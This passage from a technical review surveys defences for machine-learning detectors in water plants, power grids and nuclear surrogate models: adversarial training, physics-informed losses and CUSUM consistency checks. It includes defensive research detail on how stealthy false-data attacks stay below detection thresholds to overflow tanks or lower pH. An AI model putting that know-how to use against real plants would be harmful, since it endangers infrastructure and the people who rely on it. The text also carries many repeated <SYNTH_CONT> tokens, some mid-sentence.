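The size limit has a natural maximum. In the example, a balanced change of length 1.47 produces the readings $(9.4, 6.6, 2.8)$, which could also occur when no alarm is due. Beyond this point, the model would be trained to raise an alarm on normal readings. This conflict is especially likely with constrained perturbations, because each one produces readings that resemble a real state of the plant.

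A sensible minimum for the perturbation limit is the sensors' normal noise. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024) chose their limits this way in *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models*, which covers models that detect structural damage. On a scale-model bridge, their adversarially trained model classified 81% of records correctly when each input could change by up to 0.003, and 57% when the limit was 0.005. Models trained this way still need a separate check to catch larger changes.

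The number of inputs an attacker can change matters as much as the size of the changes. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searched for inputs that make a learned power-flow model predict a wrong voltage. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 cases, and most solutions changed two or fewer inputs. Training only on small changes to every reading could miss such attacks. The paper suggests adding training points with voltages near the relevant limit, which needs no adversarial search during training.

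Training only on perturbed records can make a model less accurate on clean data. The clean-data error rate of Yang and colleagues' bridge model rose from 0.49% to 3.02%. For a detector that reads one record a second, each extra percentage point of false alarms means up to 864 more a day. To limit the damage, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) perturbs only half of the examples in each batch. Dyrmishi and colleagues also limit it by stopping the search as soon as a perturbation fools the model, instead of continuing to the worst one.

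### What it costs

Adversarial training takes about 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues. Generating examples that respect the constraints can add far more. On botnet traffic, PGD, which ignores the constraints, took 0.12 seconds per example, while FENCE, which respects them, took 0.95 seconds. On malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds and MoEvA2, the evolutionary search that respects the constraints, took 36 seconds.

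Mustafa and colleagues' SWaT study used 410,400 normal records. At the speeds reported for malware, perturbing each record once would take 14 minutes with PGD and 171 days with MoEvA2, and adversarial training needs many passes. These are rough estimates because the model and data would differ, but MoEvA2 would still be too slow for more than a small sample of records. Nishad and colleagues mention a faster method from image recognition, training against a single perturbation that works on many inputs, but it gives the model less varied examples.

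### Results on sensor data

The SWaT study by Mustafa and colleagues is weak evidence for adversarial training, despite its reported 95% accuracy. Besides the problems described earlier, it has no baseline. The perturbed records were the only attack examples in the training data, so the study tests whether altered attacks can substitute for real ones, not whether they make a detector robust. The results were also unstable. One classifier, a decision tree, caught 46 of 53,900 attack records in its worst run and 31,973 in its best.

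Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci ran a better-controlled test on BATADAL in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments* (2024). They trained the same autoencoder in three ways: normally, adversarially, and with a "sensitivity" method that needs less computation, which adds random noise and penalises changes in the compressed representation. They then attacked each version separately with 10,000 steps of PGD. The attacker knew the model, could make changes of any size, and tried to hide 407 attack records. The table gives the share of records that the attacker failed to hide.

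| Inputs the attacker can change | Normal training | Adversarial training | Sensitivity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 22.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| 37 | 24.7% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| 25 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 25.7% |
| 13 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 39.1% |
| 1 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

Adversarial training made hiding easier in four of the five cases. In the other, with 13 inputs, it made hiding harder, but by only about nine records. In the last row, the successful attacks needed almost no change to the records, so the detector had probably missed most of them before they were altered.

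Adversarial training did better on Flatscher and colleagues' other measure, the average change needed to hide an attack. With all 51 inputs available, that average was 75% larger after training. Part of the increase may come from a difference in which records were averaged. Some attacks that were impossible to hide from the original model could be hidden from the adversarially trained one, and they would have raised the average if they needed large changes. The share of failed attacks matters more than this average when an attacker can write any value to a meter.

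The perturbations used in training may have been too small. Each search step changed an input by 0.0000007, so even 10,000 steps could move it by at most 0.007. The changes that hid attacks from the adversarially trained model averaged about 0.15 across all 51 inputs. Neither the training nor the attack used physical constraints.

The most encouraging results come from the bridge study, in which Yang and colleagues built a 1:20 model of a three-span bridge with 18 accelerometers. They towed a small car across the model in each of four states, from undamaged to badly cracked. Their classifier was 94% accurate under random noise of size 0.003, but only 26.75% accurate under a gradient attack of the same size. They then trained on examples from three attacks and added a term that separates the classes in the network's internal representation. Accuracy under the gradient attack rose to 81.08%.

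Most of this gain came from ordinary adversarial training, which reached 80.30% without the extra term. Under C&W, a stronger attack based on optimisation, accuracy was only 25.22%, although C&W examples made up a fifth of the training mix. The extra term helped more on a second structure, a three-storey laboratory frame, where it raised accuracy under C&W from 25% to 55%. The frame's classifier reads frequency responses computed from the sensor signals. The attacks changed these responses directly, so the altered responses may not match any possible set of signals.

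The accelerometers are all on one structure, so their readings are related through the way it vibrates. Yang and colleagues did not use these relationships in training or testing, so none of these three sensor studies can show whether physical constraints improve adversarial training.

### Results on other tabular data

More evidence comes from work on loan applications, network traffic, phishing and malware. Simonetto and colleagues retrained their models on feasible adversarial examples, then let the attacker make changes up to four times as large as those in training. On botnet traffic, the MoEvA2 attack's success rate against a neural network fell from 100% to 0.8%. On loan applications, it fell only from 97.48% to 85.20%, though the attack's evolutionary search needed about eight times as many generations to reach 84%.

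The loan test also compared two ways of finding feasible examples, using the same number of examples from the same original records. The MoEvA2 attack still succeeded 94.90% of the time against a model retrained on examples from C-PGD, the weaker, gradient-based search, so the stronger search produced better training data. The study did not retrain any model on unconstrained examples, so the benefit of the constraints themselves remains unknown.

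TabularBench tests five kinds of neural network on five datasets, using the combined attack CAA. It states that adversarial training improves robustness in every case, but its results contradict this.

| Data and model | Accuracy under attack, normal training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Loans, STG | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| Botnet, VIME | 40.8% | 94.0% |
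| Phishing, TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% |
| Hospital survival, STG | 50.3% | 45.2% |

These figures count only the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing pages, so a model that labels every page as phishing would score 100%. The TabNet model moved partway towards this. Its precision and recall on clean data imply that the share of genuine pages it flagged rose from about 5% to 59%. This is another reason to compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

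TabularBench also tested models with attacks that ignored the constraints. Among normally trained models, the results did not predict robustness to feasible attacks, so a designer who relied on them could choose the wrong model. However, the study did not compare training on constrained examples with training on unconstrained ones.

It added synthetic data to training, and the simplest method, Cutmix, was often the best. Cutmix replaces half of the values in one record with values from another record of the same class. On sensor data this would usually break a flow balance, since half of the flows would come from a different time.

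### Can impossible examples protect against possible attacks?

Unlike the other studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared botnet detectors trained on PGD examples, none of which satisfied the constraints, with detectors trained on FENCE examples, all of which did. They attacked every model with FENCE, using 100 search steps instead of the 5 used in training.

| Botnet data | Accuracy under attack, normal training | Accuracy under attack, either adversarial training | Clean AUC: normal / PGD / FENCE training |
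|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 97.5 / 97.3 / 96.6 |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 63.5 / 63.5 / 59.6 |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 80.0 / 78.8 / 71.9 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The impossible examples protected the detectors just as well as the feasible ones and reduced performance on clean data less, which is the opposite of what the three-flow example suggests. The likely reason is that the PGD search stopped as soon as it fooled the model, so its examples lay closer to the originals. The difference in clean performance is therefore weak evidence about the effect of constraints.

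Both attacks changed the inputs in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. On the Neris data, both made their largest change to the same input, the bytes sent from one network port. The perfect scores warrant some caution because they come from a single gradient attack.

On malware, by contrast, only retraining on examples from the realistic attack, AIMED, helped. AIMED modifies a real program and checks that it still runs. A random forest classified 76.25% of AIMED's examples correctly before retraining and 95.24% after retraining on AIMED examples. Retraining on PGD examples gave 76.83%, on MoEvA2 examples with constraints 75.75%, and on those without constraints 75.35%. Quadrupling the number of PGD and MoEvA2 examples, which take less computation to generate, made no difference.

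The two MoEvA2 versions use the same search, so comparing them is the cleanest test of how much constraint knowledge matters in training. Their results differ by 0.4 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 1,070 test programs. But both versions made tiny changes, while AIMED moved programs about 42 times the distance to the nearest benign one. The constraints might have mattered more with larger perturbations. The written constraints also captured only a small part of what makes a program work.

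For sensors, this suggests that satisfying the constraints matters less than resembling a real attack in direction and size. A falsification that hides an overflow shifts several connected readings for hours, and training on small perturbations of single records may not prepare a model for it. Running whole falsifications through a simulator or testbed would be the closest counterpart to AIMED, though slower. Ordinary adversarial training may also be a poor substitute in power grids. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) finds that gradient perturbations that easily fool image classifiers may fail against false-data detectors once they must satisfy the grid's physical constraints and stay stealthy. If feasible attacks move readings in other directions, training on unconstrained perturbations would help less than it did for botnets.

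No published study appears to have made the comparison on sensor data, including the most recent work. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs both constrained and unconstrained attacks, but only to evaluate models that are already trained. Its built-in constraints only round integer features to whole numbers and keep categories valid, so a user would have to add flow balances. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026) trains models for grid state estimation on clean data alone and includes the power-flow equations in the loss.

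## Putting physical equations into the loss or the architecture

Adversarial training shows a model examples of falsified readings. A designer can instead build the plant's equations into the model so that its outputs are physically consistent, usually training it on clean data alone. The equations can enter as a penalty in the training loss, as an output layer that satisfies them exactly, or as logical rules that link a classifier's labels. These designs often make a model more accurate, but few studies properly test whether they also make it harder to attack.

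### A penalty in the loss

A physics-informed neural network trains on a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda L_{\text{phys}}, \quad L_{\text{data}} = \sum_i \|f(z_i) - y_i\|^2, \quad L_{\text{phys}} = \sum_j \|G(f(z_j), z_j)\|^2.$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for the readings $z$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $G$ is the residual of the physical equations, which is zero when the output satisfies them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a violation counts. The physics term does not need $y$, so it can also use unlabelled records. *VERaiPHY* (2026) describes such networks as particularly useful when data are sparse and the physics is well known, but warns that any extrapolation beyond the training data needs validation.

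The penalty applies only during training. Once the model is in operation, its outputs do not have to satisfy the equations, and an unusual input can produce an output that violates them badly.

A "physics term" can also contain less physics than its name suggests. *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to estimate grid voltages from the power injected at each bus. Its physics term multiplies both the estimated and the true voltages by the grid's admittance matrix $Y$, which converts voltages to currents, and penalises the difference. This penalty, $\|Y(\hat{V} - V)\|^2$, is a second data loss that gives more weight to errors in the voltage differences between connected buses. It uses the grid's layout, but it also needs the true voltages, so it cannot use unlabelled records.

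In their 2026 study of the 118-bus grid, Falas and colleagues used a different penalty term. Their network outputs power injections as well as voltages and angles, and the penalty compares these injections with the ones the power-flow equations give for its voltages. None of the four terms in the loss compares the network's injections with the measured or true ones, so the network could satisfy the penalty for any voltages by outputting injections that match them. The penalty can improve the voltage estimates only indirectly, through the layers that all the outputs share.

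### Setting the weight

Take again the pipe that splits in two, with the balance $q_1 = q_2 + q_3$, and suppose the training data for one moment are $(10, 6, 3.5)$ litres a second, an imbalance of 0.5. If the model can fit this record freely, the estimate that minimises the loss has an imbalance of

$$\frac{0.5}{1 + 3\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$ the remaining imbalance is 0.485, so the penalty has almost no effect. With $\lambda = 100$ it is 0.002. The large weight helps if a meter error caused the imbalance. But if a leak caused it, the readings were correct, and the large weight moves the estimate to $(9.83, 6.17, 3.67)$, which is wrong for all three pipes.

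The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the units of the two losses, which usually differ. A voltage error of 1% of the nominal value adds 0.0001 to a squared loss, while a power mismatch of 5 megawatts adds 25. With equal weights, the voltage error would have almost no effect on training. Dividing each error by the normal spread of its quantity removes most of this problem.

Too large a weight on the physics loss also lets training settle on outputs that satisfy the equations without fitting the data, such as zero flow in every pipe, which satisfies flow balance. In the 2025 study, networks trained with no weight on the data loss gave unsatisfactory results on both grids.

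That study's loss had a third term for known constants, such as the fixed voltages at generator buses, and the three weights had to add up to 1. Falas and colleagues chose the weights by trying all 66 combinations in steps of 0.1 and training ten networks for each. On the 14-bus grid in steady operation, the exact mix mattered little as long as the data loss had some of the weight but not all of it. On both grids, most of the good combinations gave the data loss 10 to 20% of the weight. The search favoured physics, though, because it picked the network with the lowest test error from 650 that had a physics or constants term, but from only ten that had neither.

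The 2026 study learns the weights during training instead. For loss terms $L_m$, it minimises

$$\sum_m \left( \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-2 s_m} L_m + s_m \right),$$

where the numbers $s_m$ are trainable like the rest of the network. For a given $L_m$, the best choice is $s_m = \tfrac{1}{2} \log L_m$, which makes the weight $e^{-2 s_m}$ equal to $1/L_m$. Small losses therefore get large weights, and halving any loss is worth the same whatever its units. A further penalty applies if the physics weights together fall below the data weights. In practice, physics dominated for about the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, after which its total weight settled at about 0.38 times that of the data.

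Both methods train the network for accuracy on clean data, and the most accurate network is not necessarily the one that best resists an attacker.

### Outputs that satisfy the equations exactly

A hard-constrained network needs no penalty weight, because its last layer can only produce outputs that satisfy the equations. For the split pipe, the network can compute $q_2$ and $q_3$ and add them in its last layer to get $q_1$. Or it can compute three unconstrained flows and multiply them by the projection matrix $P$ from the earlier example, which removes any imbalance. In a power grid, the network can output only voltages and angles, and ordinary code can compute every power flow from them. Limits are also easy to include. For example, a function whose output stays between 0 and 1 can keep a tank level between empty and full.

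According to *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (2026), hard constraints often make training more stable and less sensitive to loss weights, but suitable constraint functions can be complicated to construct. Hard constraints also force every output to satisfy the model's equations, even if the equations no longer hold because a pipe is leaking or an operator has opened a breaker that was modelled as closed. A consistency check can detect this only by comparing the output with the sensor readings.

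### Rules that link a classifier's labels

When a classifier can give an input several labels at once, physical or logical relations between the labels can act as constraints. An early example, *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2020), turns rules in first-order logic into constraints on the outputs. The classifier learns to obey the rules in training and rejects inputs whose predicted labels contradict each other.

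For a water plant, a rule might be that a pump fault implies a fault at its station. If the classifier gives probabilities $p_{\text{pump}}$ and $p_{\text{station}}$, a common way to measure the violation is

$$p_{\text{pump}} (1 - p_{\text{station}}).$$

With 0.9 for the pump and 0.2 for the station, the violation is 0.72, and the system could refuse to answer. An attack that changes only one label is likely to produce such a contradiction, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid it by changing both labels together.

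Melacci and colleagues found that the constraints helped detect adversarial examples, especially when the attacker did not know them, even though training had included no attacks. They also showed how to build an adaptive attack that uses the constraints.

### Why accuracy does not imply resistance

Let $a$ be the true readings, $\delta$ the falsification, $S(a)$ the state that exact physics assigns to the readings, and $f$ the model. The model's error under attack, measured against the true state, splits into two parts:

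$$f(a+\delta) - S(a) = \underbrace{S(a+\delta) - S(a)}_{\text{correct response to false readings}} + \underbrace{f(a+\delta) - S(a+\delta)}_{\text{the model's own error}}.$$

Training with physical equations can reduce the model's own error on false readings. It cannot reduce the correct response to those readings, and a consistent false data injection can succeed through that response alone. An accuracy test measures neither quantity, because it evaluates $f(a) - S(a)$ only on normal readings.

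To see the difference in the split pipe, suppose the true flows are $(10, 6, 4)$ and a model copies the three meter readings, then projects them so that they balance exactly.

| What is wrong with the readings | Estimate | Error without projection | Error with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise of typical size $\sigma$ on each meter | Varies | 1.73$\sigma$ | 1.41$\sigma$ |
| Attacker adds 1 to the first meter | (10.67, 6.33, 4.33) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
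| Attacker adds 1 to the first and second meters | (11, 7, 4) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Adding physical equations makes this model 18% more accurate in normal operation and improves its resistance by the same proportion against an attacker who ignores the physical balance. It gives no protection against an attacker whose changes to the readings preserve that balance.

A model's own error can also be large under attack, even when the model was trained only on physical equations. *StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a network that predicts how heat spreads along a rod from the starting temperatures at 101 points. The network was trained only on the residuals of the heat equation, without any solved examples. Its error was 1.2% on clean inputs and 54% when an attacker could change each temperature by up to 0.05, on a scale where typical values are around 1. Heat conduction smooths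 out small irregularities, so the true solution hardly changed. Per unit of perturbation, the network's output changed about 85 times as much as the true solution. The network had learned to satisfy the equation for smooth starting temperatures, but not for the jagged ones the attack produced.

To show that physics-informed training makes a network resistant to attack, a study needs at least to compare it with an otherwise equal network without the physics, and to test it against an attacker who optimises attacks against it.

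### State estimation on the 118-bus grid

In their April 2026 study, Falas and colleagues trained on 14,822 clean snapshots of the IEEE 118-bus grid and tested on falsified ones. The attacker could alter the power readings in one of three zones of 10 to 16 buses. For each snapshot, an optimiser searched for the false state that was furthest from the true one while still satisfying the power-flow equations within a tolerance. Flows across the zone's border could change by about 3%, and voltages had to stay within 5% of nominal. The first regime required every residual to stay below 95% of the largest one seen in normal operation. The second also required each residual to stay close to its value before the attack.

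The table gives the mean absolute error in voltages and angles, in thousandths, averaged over the three zones.

| Network | First regime | Second regime |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned during training | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Fixed weights, tuned beforehand | 6.4 | 17.6 |
| Final learned weights, fixed from the start | 11.7 | 26.4 |
| Earlier fixed-weight design, retrained | 14.0 | 45.1 |

Learned weights reduced the error over both regimes by 55% compared with tuned fixed weights. The third row suggests that the benefit comes from changing the weights during training, not from their final values. But the table gives only one result for each network and zone, with no spread over repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of the differences.

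Every network in the comparison has a physics term, so the study is evidence for a way of setting weights but does not show whether physics helps. It reports no error on clean readings. The average covers all 118 buses, at least 102 of which lie outside the attacked zone, so a network that is more accurate everywhere would also score better under attack.

The attacker also did not optimise against the network, since the optimiser used the grid's equations but not the network's parameters or outputs. The results reflect this. The second regime, as Falas and colleagues describe it, only adds restrictions on the attacker, yet it increased the error of every network. An attacker who targeted the network could have used the more damaging falsifications in the first regime too.

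A good score on this test also does not show that a network obeys the power-flow equations. The falsified readings are consistent with a false state, so a perfect power-flow solver would return something close to that state and score badly. A network can do better than the solver only by not fully following the readings, perhaps because it has learned which states are usual. This may well be useful, but it could also make the network slow to recognise a real but unusual state.

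The 2025 study did include a network without physics. On the 118-bus grid, the physics-informed network's error was 83% lower than that network's on clean readings, and up to 76% lower when an attacker exaggerated the power readings at one bus by 10 to 30%. The advantage was no larger under attack, which suggests that it mostly reflects better general accuracy. On the 14-bus grid, the advantage grew under attack, from 57% to as much as 93%. In both cases the falsification was crude. The attacked bus on the larger grid has a load of 113 megawatts, so a 30% exaggeration adds about 34 megawatts that no other reading accounts for, and a physical constraint handles this kind of inconsistency best.

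### A graph transformer that detects grid attacks

Elnour, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack*, trained detectors whose internal connections follow the lines of the grid. Their loss function penalises mismatches between the power at a bus and the voltage, current and phase angles at the same bus. This penalty has a weight of 0.2, against 1 for the data term. The paper refers to Kirchhoff's laws, but the penalty does not link one bus to another. The printed term for reactive power has a cosine where the formula needs a sine, which may only be a misprint.

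Unlike the 118-bus study, this one has proper baselines. The table averages accuracy over seven test grids of 14 to 200 buses.

| Type of graph network | Without physics | With physics | Grids on which physics helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 76.5% | 93.3% | 7 of 7 |
| Convolutional | 85.0% | 90.9% | 7 of 7 |
| Diffusion | 87.2% | 86.7% | 3 of 7 |

The benefit of the physics penalty depends heavily on the architecture. GraphSAGE, another type of graph network, reached 91.5% without any physics, so changing the architecture gave most of the improvement that the penalty gave the transformer. The alarm thresholds may also explain part of the gain. On the 118-bus grid, the plain transformer raised no false alarms but caught only 9% of attacks, while the physics-informed one caught 82% with 0.08% false alarms. With a lower threshold, the plain transformer might have caught many more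 attacks at that 0.08% false-alarm rate.

The detectors were trained on random changes to the readings but performed well in a test on a new kind of attack, which moves load between buses while keeping the total constant. This is good evidence that they generalise. However, Elnour and colleagues did not optimise the attacks against the detectors, and they attribute the good results to the large power-flow residuals that the attacked readings left. An attacker who satisfies the equations would leave no such residuals. The study uses "robustness" to mean robustness to random sensor failures, and it suggests adversarial training only as future work.

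### Attacks on nuclear thermal-hydraulic models

Engineers increasingly replace slow physical simulations with neural operators, networks that take a set of conditions and predict a whole field, such as the pressure and velocity throughout a channel. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four neural operators trained on simulations of a type of heat exchanger relevant to advanced reactors. The 102 inputs were the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. All four had errors of 1.3 to 1.5% on clean test data.

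The attack used differential evolution, a gradient-free search that mixes and mutates candidate inputs. It could replace up to ten inputs, each with a value within one standard deviation of that input's mean. The largest errors it caused ranged from 37% to 63%, depending on the model. The table shows how often the attack changed the output by more than 30%.

| Model | 1 input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs | Effective number of sensitive inputs |
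|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 31.9 |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 31.3 |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 4.4 |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 1.0 |

The last column is a diagnostic that a designer can compute before deployment. If $s_i$ measures how strongly the whole output responds to input $i$, it is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left( \sum_i s_i \right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

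which is 1 when a single input matters and 102 when all matter equally. S-DeepONet is the easiest to attack because a few inputs have a strong effect on everything. POD-DeepONet depends on essentially one input, but its output layer can only combine 32 fixed patterns, which limits the damage. This is a hard output constraint, though not a physical equation. It limits only the largest errors, since at a threshold of 20% POD-DeepONet was the most vulnerable of the four to one-input attacks.

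A standard check compares each output with the outputs on clean data and flags those more than three standard deviations away. Every successful one-input attack passed this check. When the attacker changed three or more inputs, 0 to 28% of successful attacks passed, so the check would have caught most of the attacks in the high-success columns.

All four models were trained on ordinary squared error with no physics term, so the study shows that accuracy does not make a model resistant to attack, but it does not test physics-informed training. It also measures error as the change from the model's prediction before the attack, which combines the correct response to the new inputs with the model's error. On three of the four models, every successful one-input attack changed the inlet velocity or temperature. Even a perfect model would predict a change in flow of about a fifth if the velocity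 rose from 4.0 to 4.77 metres a second, which the limits allow. Running the simulator on the falsified inputs would have separated the correct response from the model's error.

Roy and colleagues restricted each input only to a range, though they call the perturbations physically plausible. In the simulations, the heat flux follows half a sine wave and falls to zero at the ends of the channel. Attacks on S-DeepONet concentrated on the last few points, inserting values of at least 6.3 kilowatts per square metre beside neighbours near zero. A simple comparison of neighbouring points would probably detect these attacks. Protecting the inlet velocity and temperature sensors would block the one-input attacks on the other three models.

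### Training the model to respond correctly

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to give the same output for a perturbed input as for the original. This is wrong for a model of a physical system, whose output should change when its inputs do. Two methods from 2026 instead train the model to give the correct output for the perturbed input.

Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, responded to the nuclear study. Their method attacks the model to find its weak spots, runs a solver on inputs perturbed there, and adds the solver's answers to the training data. They also put a small autoencoder in front of the model to filter out perturbations. On Burgers' equation, a standard test problem for fluid flow, the two defences together reduced the error under attack from 12.15% to 0.83%, and the error on clean inputs from 3.27% to 1.21%.

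The reported error under attack looks too low, because it is below the clean error. The attacker could set the perturbation to zero, so a thorough search on the same inputs should find an error at least as high as the clean one. Either the two figures come from different inputs, or the search did not find the worst case. The test also used the same family of smooth, bump-shaped perturbations as the training, and each figure comes from a single run.

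StablePDENet appeared in January 2026, before the nuclear study, and needs no solver during training. Huang and colleagues first search for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the physics loss, then train on that loss at the perturbed input. They add a penalty on how much the equation's residual $r$ changes:

$$\frac{\|r(a+\delta) - r(a)\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2 + 10^{-6}}.$$

They set its weight so that it initially makes up 10% of the total loss. A penalty on changes in the output would be simpler, but it would also suppress correct responses. For a linear equation $Au = Ba$, with solution $u = S(a)$, the residual is

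$$r(a) = A f(a) - B a = A \left( f(a) - S(a) \right),$$

so the residual is $A$ times the model's own error. If the residual changes little under a perturbation, that error also changes little, by at most the size of $A^{-1}$ times the change in the residual.

The table gives errors on clean inputs and under the smaller of two attacks.

| Equation | Physics loss only: clean / attacked | With adversarial training | StablePDENet |
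|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.2% / 54% | 2.0% / 5.3% | 2.3% / 2.7% |
| Poisson | 6.6% / 791% | 2.6% / 4.1% | 1.5% / 2.6% |
| Burgers | 6.4% / 43% | 7.3% / 15.1% | 7.2% / 9.6% |

Adversarial training on the physics loss accounted for most of the improvement, and the extra penalty reduced the remaining error by roughly a third to a half. On the heat equation, using both nearly doubled the clean error. Huang and colleagues computed the attacks against the network with only a physics loss and reused them on the two defended networks, so the results do not show the worst case for the defended networks.

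Both methods measure error against the correct solution for the falsified input. They would therefore not count consistent false readings from a plant's sensors as an error, even if those readings hid an overflowing tank.

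## Checking physical consistency at run time

A model trained with physical equations can still produce a high-confidence output from readings that violate them. A run-time consistency check is a separate program that catches such violations by testing the readings, or the model's estimates, while the plant operates. It can block the model's output when these values are physically inconsistent. The check can be added to any model without retraining the model, and an engineer can often trace its alarms to a particular pipe or tank.

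### Building the check

The check first computes a residual for each constraint. In the earlier pipe example, true flows of $(10, 6, 4)$ litres a second satisfy $q_1 = q_2 + q_3$. If an attacker changes the third reading to 3.8, the residual is 0.2.

A plant has many residuals in different units, so the check divides each one by its normal spread on attack-free data. If the pipe imbalance has a standard deviation of 0.1 on that data, a residual of 0.2 becomes 2, which can be compared with the scaled residual from a tank balance measured in millimetres.

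The scaled residuals can go into one score or into separate tests. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues, who estimate pedestrian flows from street counters, use one score:

$$z = (y - \hat{y})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y - \hat{y}) + \lambda \|r\|^2.$$

The first term measures how far the counts $y$ are from the model's forecast $\hat{y}$, scaled by the covariance $\Sigma$ of normal forecast errors. The second measures how badly the estimated flows violate conservation at the street junctions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A single score needs only one threshold, but it can miss one large violation, as the chi-squared detector can.

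Separate tests avoid this and show which relation failed, but their false alarms add up. Mu and colleagues run ten checks on a simulated water network. For most of these checks, about 2.5% of event-free runs exceed the threshold. If the checks were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm in 22% of event-free runs. Dividing the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests keeps the total within that rate, but it requires wider tolerances.

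A consistency check needs a separate limit on unmetered flows. Pedestrians enter and leave the street network through shops and stations, so Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues add a learned term for these flows and bound its size. Without the bound, the term could offset any violation and hide it. Unmetered consumption in a water network raises the same problem.

Finally, the check compares each score with its threshold. If a score is above the threshold, the system can reject the reading, switch to a fallback or call an operator.

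### Single readings and running totals

A single-sample test checks each moment separately, so with a tolerance of 0.3, the imbalance of 0.2 always passes. The CUSUM detector described earlier is a cumulative test. It keeps a running total of how far the residuals $r_k$ exceed an allowance $b$ for normal noise. With $b = 0.1$, a constant residual of 0.2 adds 0.1 per reading, so the total reaches a threshold of 1.0 at the tenth reading.

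This rule also limits an attacker who knows it. Each reading changes the sum by at least $|r_k| - b$, so an attack that keeps the sum below a threshold $h$ for $n$ readings must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} |r_k| < h + nb.$$

With one reading a second, this gives the largest volume of water by which the meters can disagree without an alarm.

| Length of attack | Single-sample test, tolerance 0.3 | CUSUM, $b = 0.1$, $h = 1.0$ |
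|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3 litres | 1.1 litres |
| 5 seconds | 1.5 litres | 1.5 litres |
| 1 minute | 18 litres | 7 litres |
| 1 hour | 1,080 litres | 361 litres |

CUSUM allows a larger jump at the start, so both tests are worth running. Over a long attack, the allowance $b$ matters most. It must exceed the average size of the residual during normal operation, which is 0.08 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so an allowance of 0.1 is already close to the minimum. Lowering it further requires better meters or a better model of the process.

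CUSUM makes the learned alarm in the pipe example moderately harder to evade. An attacker who has to keep the alarm silent for hours can sustain an imbalance of only 0.1, compared with 0.3 under the single-sample test. This raises the length of the smallest change that works from 1.237 to 1.389. The attack still works, but it has to lower the third reading by 1.1 instead of 0.9.

### How much damage an undetected attack can do

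Researchers usually compare detectors by plotting the share of attacks detected against the false-alarm rate. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) pointed out that this fails against an attacker who knows the detector. The attacker adjusts the falsification to stay below any threshold the defender picks, so the detection rate is always zero.

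They proposed plotting two other quantities, the expected time between false alarms and the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause in a variable that matters for safety, such as a tank level. The better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. They recommended measuring false alarms on recordings from real plants, and damage on testbeds or in simulations, because attacking a working utility is unsafe.

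Urbina and colleagues tried this on SWaT, where a controller doses acid to keep the pH near 7. Below a pH of 5, the water damages filter membranes and pipes. A simple linear model with CUSUM detected every ordinary attack they launched, including one on the acid pump that a single-sample test missed. But a stealthy attacker who stayed below the CUSUM threshold could push the pH under 5 in less than three minutes, even against a more detailed linear model. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely. The extra time helps only if another safeguard, such as a second pH meter, can take effect.

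In a second experiment, the attacker tried to overflow a tank. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker has to hide a difference of 0.3 metres between the reported and actual levels. With single-sample tests, the attacker could overflow the tank undetected unless the threshold was so tight that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill at a setting that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

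Both tests used the same mass balance, so the result is good evidence for cumulative tests, which most earlier studies had not used. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the estimate of one every 170 minutes comes from eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms. Urbina and colleagues consider this rate tolerable, but it amounts to eight or nine false alarms a day for a single tank.

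Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, applied the same approach to a drone and a small autonomous car. Their check predicts the next sensor values from the vehicle's equations of motion and runs CUSUM on the prediction errors. They compared it with an earlier design that used a linear model and added up errors over three-second windows. A weakness of that design is that the total resets to zero after each window. In one test, a stealthy 20-second attack on the altitude reading crashed the drone under the earlier design, while under SAVIOR it drifted slightly and recovered.

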